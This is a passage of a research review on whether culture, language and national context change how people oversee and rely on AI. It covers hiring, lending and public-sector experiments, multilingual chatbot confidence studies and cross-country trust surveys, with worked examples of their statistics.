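Warning deciders that their AI would take gender and nationality into account also had little effect on how fair they rated it.

### Gender and nationality

Without AI, the deciders slightly favoured women. The published regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI, mainly among male deciders. The "reduced gender bias" with the fair AI was therefore a reduction in bias against men.

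The same regression implies a different pattern for nationality. Without AI, German deciders chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian deciders did so about 51% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the Germans discriminated by nationality and the Italians did not. Alternatively, both groups may have favoured their compatriots by about the same amount while also leaning slightly towards Germans. The evidence for favouring compatriots is strong, but the shared lean is not statistically significant in this regression. It is therefore more certain that both groups favoured their compatriots than that the Germans were the more biased group.

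The fair AI did not change the Germans' bias against Italians. It gave no grade for nationality, so deciders who cared about nationality saw nothing on the screen that countered their preference. The discriminatory AI made deciders less likely to choose Italians. Its grades for nationality influenced choices more clearly than its grades for gender, although it gave gender much more weight.

The full report contradicts itself on whether the discriminatory AI influenced Italian or German decision-makers more. One passage describes a larger change among Italians, who had no bias against Italian applicants without the AI. This would mean that they followed the AI's advice against their own compatriots. According to another passage, the AI influenced Germans more than Italians to favour Germans, which would mean that the advice had most effect on people who already favoured Germans.

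### What else differed between the two countries

| | Banking, Germany | Banking, Italy | Human resources, Germany | Human resources, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or higher | 81% | 43% | 79% | 38% |
| Never use decision software for this work | 32% | 7% | 25% | 14% |
| Employer has a diversity policy | 76% | 67% | 76% | 65% |
| Relied on the AI (1 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
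| Thought the AI was fair (1 to 4) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Used instinct rather than reason (1 to 4) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Prejudice against Italians (1 to 3, where 2 is none) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Acceptable to choose by nationality (1 to 4) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Italians and Germans did not differ significantly in how much they said they relied on the AI. The professions differed more, with human-resources staff reporting more reliance than bankers. These self-reports are weak evidence about behaviour, because people who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it. The experiment therefore can't show that Italians and Germans oversee machines equally well.

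The groups also differed in ways that could hide or mimic a cultural difference. The Germans were much better educated, while the Italians had more experience with decision software, held more senior positions and worked in larger firms. The Germans reported more diverse workplaces and better diversity policies, yet they were slightly more prejudiced against Italians and women. A company's diversity policy is evidently a poor guide to how its staff will choose.

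### What company norms add

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, most of them Italian, and seven Italians later joined two workshops held only in Italian. This part of the study therefore can't compare the countries, but it helps explain why people might let a discriminatory recommendation stand.

Many interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer. When asked about a recommendation that favoured certain applicants, some said it depended on company policy and were reluctant to challenge that policy even if they noticed the bias. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

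Company rules can also make it harder to disagree with an AI. Another German banker explained that staff could disagree with the AI's assessment of a loan applicant if they had a good justification, such as having met the customer and found them credible. Staff who agreed with the AI apparently needed no justification. In signal detection terms, such a rule raises the threshold for objecting without making staff worse at spotting errors. These rules could differ as much between two banks in the same city as between two countries.

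The Italian bankers in the workshop wanted to know how earlier decisions had turned out, and said they would trust an AI more after seeing that its recommendations had worked. Lenders have few chances to calibrate their trust this way, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether a rejected applicant would have. Several participants also doubted that software could judge an interview. They thought they were good at judging soft qualities and unusual circumstances, which is plausible, but prejudice is also hardest to detect in those judgements.

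### What employees in 47 countries admit

The Melbourne survey covers far more countries, but it relies on self-reports. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. Both figures include people who said this happened only rarely.

| How often at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
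|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because of AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

These figures cover the whole sample, so they can't show whether employees in emerging economies are more careless than those in advanced ones. The survey does compare the two groups on some conditions that could affect how carefully people work.

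| Employees | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least every few months | 49% | 72% |
| Trust AI at work | 45% | 63% |
| Worry about being left behind if they don't use it | 42% | 56% |
| Say their employer regularly monitors its AI systems | 52% | 71% |
| Say someone is accountable for overseeing AI use | 55% | 72% |

The last two rows cover only employers that use AI. Among individual countries, trust in AI at work ranged from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria. At least 80% of employees used AI regularly in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, compared with fewer than half in most advanced economies.

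People in emerging economies such as India and Nigeria report both more trust in AI and more knowledge of it. In the researchers' statistical model, people who trusted AI more at work reported less critical engagement with it, such as verifying its output (a coefficient of −0.24), but knowing more about AI predicted more critical engagement, and more strongly (0.41). These results are therefore no clear reason to expect worse checking in those countries.

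### More errors, more use or more candour?

Suppose a later survey found that more employees admitted AI mistakes in one country than in another. Heavier use alone could explain the difference. If each use of AI carries a 2% chance of a mistake, about 18% of people who use it 10 times will make at least one, compared with about 64% of those who use it 50 times. The second group would look more than three times as careless, even though both groups were equally careful each time.

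Unequal candour could hide this difference. If only a third of those in the second group who had made a mistake admitted it, 21% would report one, and the two countries would look nearly the same. Gillespie and colleagues kept the survey anonymous but think people may still have under-reported their careless use, and there is no reason to assume they did so equally in all 47 countries.

People also have to notice a mistake before they can admit it. Someone who never checks an AI's figures may honestly report fewer errors than a careful colleague. Some of the survey's results fit this explanation. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and how often they used AI did not fully explain the gap. Yet they were more likely to say that they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%). Training may have made them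 more aware of their lapses, or more willing to admit them. They may also just tend to agree with more statements in a questionnaire.

Experience of mistakes may even improve oversight. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56% in Brazil, and trust fell noticeably in 10 of the 17 countries with earlier figures, while use increased. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees had encountered more errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, overseers might judge better when to trust AI in countries where more people admit mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to count errors in the work itself as well as survey employees.

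### Public officials and selective adherence

Government and public administration is one of the sectors where employees use AI least. But after accounting for frequency of use, the researchers found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate use. Public officials may therefore need as much checking as other office workers, and their mistakes can deprive people of benefits or liberty.

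Evidence on how officials treat algorithmic advice is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews cases in which police followed incorrect advice even though they were supposed to oversee the algorithm and did not have to obey it. Judges across the United States, by contrast, regularly departed from algorithmic advice, which usually made decisions worse.

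People may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that police officers were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation if it matched their professional intuition. This need not be harmful, because an experienced officer's intuition may be right, but the officer will tend to miss the AI's errors that agree with it.

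The danger is greater when the prior view is a stereotype. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an earlier experiment in which they showed Dutch participants predictions of how well teachers would perform. They found selective adherence, with participants more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the cause seems to be how people treat advice that fits their views rather than special trust in machines.

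When Busuioc and Alon-Barkat repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find the pattern. They ran this study shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that helped decide whose childcare benefits to investigate, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, recent events in a country can change how its officials oversee an algorithm. The researchers also set out to test whether people adhere less selectively if they know beforehand that they will be held accountable for their decisions.

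The experiment in Italy and Germany comes closest to a test in other countries, although it involved private-sector staff and a different task. Gaudeul and colleagues write that decision-makers followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. But this would happen even if everyone gave the AI the same weight. Suppose that, without the AI, one recruiter picks a German over an Italian 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. If an AI that recommends Germans raises each rate by five percentage points, the recruiters will agree with it 65% and 55% of the time, so the first will seem to follow it more even though it influenced both equally.

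The group that worked without AI makes it possible to tell these apart. Deciders who preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. The deciders' preferences and the AI's grades therefore seem to have added together, with neither strengthening the other's effect. This is weaker than the selective adherence found in the Dutch experiment, but the practical result is similar, because overseers' prejudices still affect their decisions whatever advice they receive. OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural science in Italy's public administration, already lists selective adherence among the risks of giving AI tools to civil servants.

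### The same safeguard, different victims

Prejudices differ from place to place, so selective adherence could make the same safeguard fail different groups in different countries. For example, two countries might use the same software to flag benefit claims for suspected fraud. In each country, the software wrongly flags 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y, and an official reviews every flag. Officials in country A suspect group X of cheating, so they clear only 40% of the innocent people in that group, compared with 70% in group Y. In country B, officials suspect group Y, and the rates are reversed.

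| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people from group X still accused | 60 | 30 |
| Innocent people from group Y still accused | 30 | 60 |
| Overall catch rate | 55% | 55% |

Officials in both countries would look equally good if only their overall catch rates were compared. An audit in country B would show that human review protects group X fairly well, but a ministry in country A that relied on this result would be wrong about the people most at risk there. Testing the software alone would reveal nothing in either country, because it makes the same number of false accusations against each group.

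## Does the language of a chatbot change how far people rely on it?

Overseers in different countries often read a system's output in different languages. A chatbot's wording also suggests how far to trust an answer, since "it must be Lilongwe" sounds safer to accept than "it might be Lilongwe". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined whether this cue works equally well across languages. Bilingual people relied on a chatbot more in Japanese than in English, even when its answers sounded unsure.

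### How chatbots express certainty

Hedges such as "I think it could be" signal that an answer may be wrong, while expressions of certainty such as "it is definitely" encourage readers to accept it. Linguists have found that languages differ in how often speakers use each. Japanese speakers routinely hedge, English and French speakers prefer moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure", and German and Mandarin speakers express certainty more often.

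Rathi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Model answers rarely include a level of certainty unless someone asks for it, so each prompt contained ten sample answers, five confident and five unsure. Three people per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

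GPT-4o largely followed each language's conventions for expressing certainty. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers but about 4% of its English ones. It expressed strong certainty in 42% of answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

Its confident answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used, so readers could learn almost nothing from their wording about whether an answer was right.

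### The same person in two languages

For the human part of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced hardly any hedges in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, with the order of the languages randomized. Below each question, they saw only the opening words of the chatbot's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose either to use that answer or to look the question up later.

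If the researchers had instead compared Japanese people reading Japanese with Americans reading English, any gap could have come from the language or from differences in how much the two groups trusted AI, knew about geography or liked looking things up. These differences largely cancel out when the same bilingual people do both halves of the test.

Participants relied on 54.5% of confident answers in French, while the average for English across all three bilingual groups was 66.3%. Most of this 12-point gap seems to come from differences between the French speakers and the other groups rather than from the language itself, because Rathi and colleagues found that the same French speakers treated French and English phrases much the same.

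The Japanese speakers did rely on the chatbot more in Japanese than in English, whether it expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. We can't fully tell why from this design, because one of the two languages was presumably a second language for most participants, and people may interpret expressions of certainty differently in a language they learned later.

### Calculating the risk of over-reliance

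Rathi and colleagues combine the readers' behaviour with the model's errors in one figure:

over-reliance risk = reliance rate on confident answers × share of confident answers that are wrong

A reader who sees a confident English answer from GPT-4o would have about a 7.5% chance of relying on it and being misled (66.3% × 11.3%). In Japanese, the chance would be 11.7%, calculated before rounding (78.9% × 14.9%).

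| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Over-reliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Over-reliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Over-reliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

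The risk of relying on a confident but wrong answer from GPT-4o is almost 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. People relied on confident answers 1.19 times as often in Japanese, and those answers were wrong 1.32 times as often, so greater reliance accounts for less than half of the difference. With Llama 3.1 70B, the model's errors account for even more of the gap. A model that made fewer confident errors in Japanese could therefore remove much of the extra risk, even if people relied on it just as often.

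The comparison also loses some of the benefit of testing the same people twice, because the English reliance rate is an average over all the bilingual groups, while the Japanese rate comes only from the Japanese speakers. The Japanese rate is based on five confident phrases and 45 people, so its margin of error is at least five percentage points.

### Why extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers

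GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, but Rathi and colleagues conclude that this does not make Japanese readers safer, because those readers discount the hedges.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in each language. It hedges 10 of them in English and 60 in Japanese, and sounds certain in the rest. If English readers accept 66% of the confident answers and 25% of the hedged ones, they accept about 62 wrong answers. If Japanese readers accepted each kind at the same rates, they would accept only about 41. But if they accept 79% of the confident answers and half of the hedged ones, they also accept about 62, so the extra hedging doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers accepted.

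The evidence that hedges fail in Japanese comes from a comparison of the same people in two languages, in which they relied on hedged answers more in Japanese. The 11.7% doesn't show this, because the acceptance rates for hedged answers in this example are invented and the risk formula leaves hedged answers out.

The formula also leaves out how often a model sounds confident. GPT-4o sounded confident in 42% of its English answers, so about 3 in every 100 answers would be confident, wrong and accepted. If it sounded confident in fewer than about 27% of its Japanese answers, Japanese readers would accept fewer confident wrong answers than English readers, even though each confident answer would carry a higher risk in Japanese.

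Discounting a hedge can also be sensible. Many Japanese sentences end in *to omou*, "I think", and a reader who treated each one as a warning would check nearly everything. GPT-4o was only slightly less accurate when it hedged, so most of its hedged answers were right. Hedges are useful warnings only if they appear mainly on answers likely to be wrong.

Some of the difference may come from how the raters sorted the phrases. They classed "I think it is X" as weak in Japanese but as moderate in French and German. Trust questionnaires have a similar problem, because the same score can mean different things in different countries. If the Japanese "weak" group contains milder hedges than the English one, people would rely on those phrases more even without discounting the hedges. However, the Japanese speakers also relied more on moderate and strong phrases, which the sorting explains less easily.

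### Limits of the trivia task

The participants never saw the chatbot's full answer, so they had no chance to notice a mistake in it. The experiment therefore measures how wording changes people's threshold for relying on an answer, but not how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. The risk formula assumes that people accept confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. A doctor or loan officer who can see the answer and knows the subject should accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

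The formula also combines reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from exam questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. People may be more careful with a medical question than with a trivia question. Choosing to look something up "later" also took no effort in the experiment.

GPT-4o was instructed to express its certainty, but it did so in only 29% of its English answers, compared with 77% of its Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues discarded the answers that didn't, so the model's English and Japanese error rates come from different selections of the same questions. Llama 3.1 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time in both languages, and its confident answers were still wrong more often in Japanese (53%) than in English (36%), although Meta did not officially support Japanese in that model.

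In everyday use, most chatbot answers contain no phrase expressing confidence or doubt. People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is", even more than on confident ones. How a chatbot words its hedges may therefore matter less than whether it hedges at all.

The participants were also volunteers with advanced English, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Someone who reads only Japanese has fewer sources for checking an answer. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who didn't know both languages over-relied on machine translations because they had no way to evaluate them, not because they were confident in them. If the same is true of chatbots, results from bilingual volunteers could understate the risk of over-reliance for people who read only one language.

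### Newer models and languages with less training data

No published study appears to have repeated the reliance experiment with a model from 2026, or in a language with little training data such as Tamil or Yoruba. But researchers have tested how often newer models are wrong in different languages, and whether the models' confidence is lower in languages where they make more errors.

On some tasks, models are now almost equally accurate across major languages. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 questions from an international school test in 43 languages. With high reasoning effort, the models averaged 95.7% and 96.6% respectively, and GPT-5.1 scored 96.8% in both English and Japanese. If a model's confident answers were wrong equally often in these two languages, and readers still behaved as they did in the experiment, the risk of relying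 on a wrong answer would be only 1.19 times as high in Japanese as in English. With an error rate of 3%, for example, the risk would be 2.4% in Japanese and 2.0% in English.

Models do much worse on local knowledge. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages and tested 21 models on them. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 in English and 48.0 in Japanese, but the Japanese questions were harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the language. Checking in English would seldom help, because the researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

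A model can also decline to answer, which readers can't discount the way they might discount a hedge. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 39% of the time and gave a wrong answer 22% of the time, while GPT-5.5 declined 2% of the time and was wrong 43% of the time. The drawback of this caution is that Claude Opus 4.7 also gave fewer right answers (40% against 55%).

Chatbot performance still falls further below English in languages with less training data. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives exam scores for earlier Claude models as a percentage of each model's English score. One model reached 96.9% in Japanese, 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba, while the weakest model listed scored 52.7% in Yoruba.

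Lower accuracy would do less harm if the model's confidence fell with it. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 25 models that choose between options and report a probability for each. Across 13 other languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9.

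Human oversight can depend on a model's confidence, because some systems send a case to a person only when that confidence is below a threshold. Du and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the answers accepted in English were right, then used the same threshold in Tamil.

| Per 1,000 cases | English | Tamil, same threshold | Tamil, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 850 | 800 | 600 |
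| Wrong among those accepted | About 43 | About 80 | About 30 |
| Sent to a person | 150 | 200 | 400 |

With the English threshold, the Tamil overseers would get more cases to review, yet almost twice as many errors would never reach them. To restore 95% accuracy, they would have to review more than two and a half times as many cases as their English-speaking colleagues. If both teams had the same number of staff, the Tamil team would have much less time per case and might catch a smaller share of errors for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' culture.

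The choice of model can matter more than the language. Eight of the 25 models, all built on Qwen3.8, lost 14 to 18 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

These newer tests use numerical confidence, which readers usually don't see, and putting it into words can distort it further. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. People would then rely on the answer too little, so a mismatch in wording doesn't always lead to over-reliance.

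### Email drafts in a familiar style

Models still adapt their style to the language of the request. Sakai and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash draft workplace emails. Drafts from Japanese prompts contained 10.5 apologies, polite forms and indirect phrases per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts. In an experiment with Japanese and American employees, they also tested whether people keep more of a draft in a familiar style.

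| Share of the final email that came from the draft | Familiar style | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American participants | 0.945 | 0.937 |

The Japanese participants kept significantly more of the indirect, apologetic draft than of the direct one, a difference of about five words in a 150-word email. The difference was not significant for the Americans, who kept nearly everything. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email too blunt for a Japanese superior has worse social consequences than one too polite for an American superior, so the Japanese participants had more reason to edit.

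These figures cover only people who asked for a draft both times they could, which 97% of the Japanese participants did but 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who never asked for one said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If emails written without a draft count as zero, and people who used only one draft kept as much of it as those who used two, the Americans took just under 70% of their text from the AI and the Japanese about 86%. The Americans therefore relied on the AI less overall, even though those who used drafts edited them slightly less.

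The amount of an AI draft that people keep is a poor measure of how carefully they check it for errors. Suppose a 100-word draft gives the wrong date for a meeting. An employee who corrects only the date keeps 99% of the draft. Another who rewrites the greeting and the apology but leaves the wrong date might keep 80%, and so would seem to rely on the AI less despite sending the mistake. To test whether a familiar style makes people less watchful, researchers could put the same wrong date in both the direct and the apologetic draft and count how many people in each country correct it.

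## Are the differences between countries really cultural?

When people in two countries use a machine differently, the cause may be culture or any other difference between the groups. One group may know more about AI, find the task easier, have worse alternatives to the machine or work under stricter rules. Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but more often by surveying trust than by measuring oversight.

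### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with parts of the picture hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each.

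Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst in an average of eight out of nine rounds, and could keep their answer or switch. Some advisers were described as having had "extensive testing and training", and others as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

They also gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 for background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with little background to avoid AI, people with some to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to judge it best. As background increased, the chance of switching after AI advice did rise and then fall.

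| Chance of switching after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The drop in switching among people with the most background in AI is less certain than the rise before it. The published coefficients imply a switching rate of 16% only at a perfect overall score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, they imply about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom. Switching peaks at a score of about 0.42 in the model, but near the mean score of 0.23 in the raw averages. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so in the model, more background in AI went with more switching for most people.

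Experience could therefore produce a difference between countries that looks cultural, but probably a small one. If typical scores in two countries were 0.15 and 0.30, the model would predict switching rates of about 23% and 24%.

Skill at the task mattered more. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. If people in one country found the aircraft harder to tell apart, they would seem to rely on AI more.

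Switching also includes both good and bad reliance, since people switch when they correct a mistake and when they give up a right answer for a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Two countries with the same switching rate could therefore get very different results from the AI.

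The participants also had little ability to judge the advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was right only about half the time, even when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment therefore shows when people defer to an adviser, but provides little evidence about how competent overseers treat a reliable system.

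### What country fixed effects do

Neither the preprint nor its appendix gives switching rates for individual countries, and the abstract of Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 journal article mentions no national differences. The statistical models include country fixed effects, which give every country its own baseline:

chance of switching = country's baseline + effect of AI background + effects of other factors

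Suppose people switch 18% of the time in one country and 28% in another. The country baselines absorb this average gap, so the model estimates the effect of AI background by comparing people within the same country. Horowitz and Kahn needed this to keep differences between countries from distorting the estimate.

But a country's baseline combines culture with wealth, schooling, the translation of the questions and everything else its participants share, including how they were sampled. The Russian and Chinese participants all lived in cities, and one polling company ran the survey in the United States and Russia while another ran it in the other seven countries. Fixed effects remove all these differences together without separating them, so if Horowitz and Kahn published the nine baselines, readers would learn how much the countries differed but not why.

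### Training and working conditions

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of rounds when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the other group, after adjustment for other factors.

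The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested an adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public's rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, and took the test three years after the public did. They all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The study adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI but not country, so part of the apparent effect of training could be a difference between countries. Comparing the cadets only with American students would avoid this problem.

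The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of rounds. This probably overstates how often they were too sceptical, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right. Such a participant had no reason to switch but would count as rejecting the advice. With AI advice in four out of nine cases, 702 people would have received it in about 1,560 of their easier rounds, whether or not they were already right, which is close to the 1,592 rounds in the analysis.

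Working conditions can matter as well as training. The German bank asked staff to justify disagreeing with its AI, but apparently not agreeing with it, and that rule would discourage employees of any nationality from objecting. Before attributing a gap between two countries to culture, researchers would have to make sure such rules were the same in both.

### Wealth, education and democracy

Surveys cover more countries than experiments, so they seem better suited to separating the causes of national differences. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the polling firm Ipsos in 31 countries. The title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the populations that psychologists study most. Howell found that people in countries with higher incomes, more education and stronger democratic institutions were less willing to trust AI. A country's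 democracy score was the most reliable of these predictors, according to Howell's summary in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

People in some countries may trust AI more because they expect to gain more from it. Howell suggests that people who deal with inconsistent or corrupt officials may prefer a precise algorithm. People who can't easily see a doctor also have more to gain from an AI doctor. Someone from Sweden might feel the same way in their position. Howell also suggests a more psychological explanation, that people in WEIRD societies rely on institutions to make dealings with strangers safe, and may hesitate to trust AI until those institutions regulate it.

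Institutions can affect trust without a change in culture. *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* cites an experiment in which participants trusted strangers more after experiencing simulated institutions that deterred corruption. It also describes a large literature in which people in WEIRD societies report more trust in strangers. In the surveys of AI, however, people in richer and more democratic countries report less trust. Many predictions about culture and automation assume that people extend their habits of trust from other people to machines, and this difference counts against that assumption.

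*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used the 47 countries of the Melbourne survey to test whether culture could explain the link between democracy and attitudes to AI. Its measure of culture was a separate index of individualism, available for 42 of those countries. The table shows how many standard deviations trust in AI changed for a rise of one standard deviation in democracy or individualism.

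| Also in the model | Democracy | Individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| Age, gender, education and national income | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.46 |
| The above and AI literacy | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

Individualism looks like a strong cultural influence in the first two rows, but most of its effect disappears when the model includes AI literacy, which covers people's knowledge of AI, their training and how well they think they can use it. Perhaps people in collectivist countries trust AI more because they happen to know more about it. But if collectivism also leads people to take up AI, literacy is one of the ways culture affects trust, and adjusting for it removes part of culture's effect from the estimate. Survey response habits could produce the same result, since people who agree readily would report both more trust and more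 ability. The data can't show which explanation is right.

The number of countries is also too small for so many factors. The last row has 12 predictors and 42 countries, or fewer than four countries per predictor. The predictors overlap too, because rich countries tend to be more educated, democratic and individualist. A rough formula shows what this costs:

effective number of countries = number of countries × (1 − R²)

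Here R² is the share of one factor's variation that the others can predict. If wealth, education and democracy predict 80% of the variation in individualism, 47 countries provide about as much information on individualism as nine countries would if the factors were unrelated. Neighbouring countries with a shared history, such as Norway and Sweden, add even less because they are not independent examples.

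A few unusual countries can therefore change the result. When Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the estimated effect of democracy on trust went from −0.17 to −0.29 in their model with all the controls except individualism. Exceptions are also easy to find. Economics Observatory notes that richer countries are more pessimistic about AI, but it lists South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria as the most positive, and these have very different incomes, political systems and cultures.

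### The dispute over Hofstede's scores

Researchers also need a sound measure of culture, and many who study automation use Hofstede's scores. Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, attacked these scores in a 2002 article subtitled *A Triumph of Faith – A Failure of Analysis*. Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires, but McSweeney pointed out that they were spread very unevenly across countries. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds of the survey, and 15 had fewer than 200, including Taiwan and Turkey.

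McSweeney also questioned whether IBM employees could represent a nation. Hofstede reasoned that employees with the same employer and similar jobs differed mainly in nationality, so any gap between them must be national. McSweeney replied that working for IBM could mean different things in different countries. A job at an American computer company in 1970 may have been ordinary in the United States but unusual in Turkey, where it could have attracted unusual people. McSweeney's deeper objection was that Hofstede had assumed each nation has one culture that shows in any group of its citizens, so he could not use the survey to prove that such a culture exists.

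Hofstede replied in the same journal that he was measuring differences between countries, so his samples had to match each other but didn't have to represent whole populations. He agreed that nations are not ideal units for studying culture, but said they are usually the only ones available. He had also argued that about 50 respondents per country would be enough if they were similar in the relevant ways. That could be true for large differences, but with 50 people in each of two countries, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so anything smaller could easily be chance.

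The best support for Hofstede's findings is that other researchers have found similar patterns in other data. Merritt's survey of pilots reproduced Hofstede's national differences in power distance and individualism. Lin and Gelfand's index of collectivism, which uses census figures on divorce, family size and how many generations live together, correlates with his scores. Differences in individualism therefore seem to reflect more than how people answer questionnaires, though wealth can also affect families in these ways.

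These replies support using the scores to describe countries, but not to describe the particular people in an experiment, as the drone students' own answers showed. Hofstede's argument for matched samples also applies only if the samples match, and few cross-country studies of automation use matched samples.

### From a national average to one overseer

A pattern among countries can reverse among the people within them. Howell reports that trust in AI was lower in countries with more education and income, but that within countries, people with more education and income generally trusted it more.

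| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI, among people without a degree | 50% | 30% |
| Trust AI, among people with a degree | 65% | 45% |
| Have a degree | 20% | 60% |
| Trust AI, whole population | 53% | 39% |

Suppose Country B is better educated and trusts automation less than Country A, but graduates in both countries trust it more than non-graduates do. An employer who inferred from the national averages that graduates would be sceptical overseers would be wrong in both countries. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

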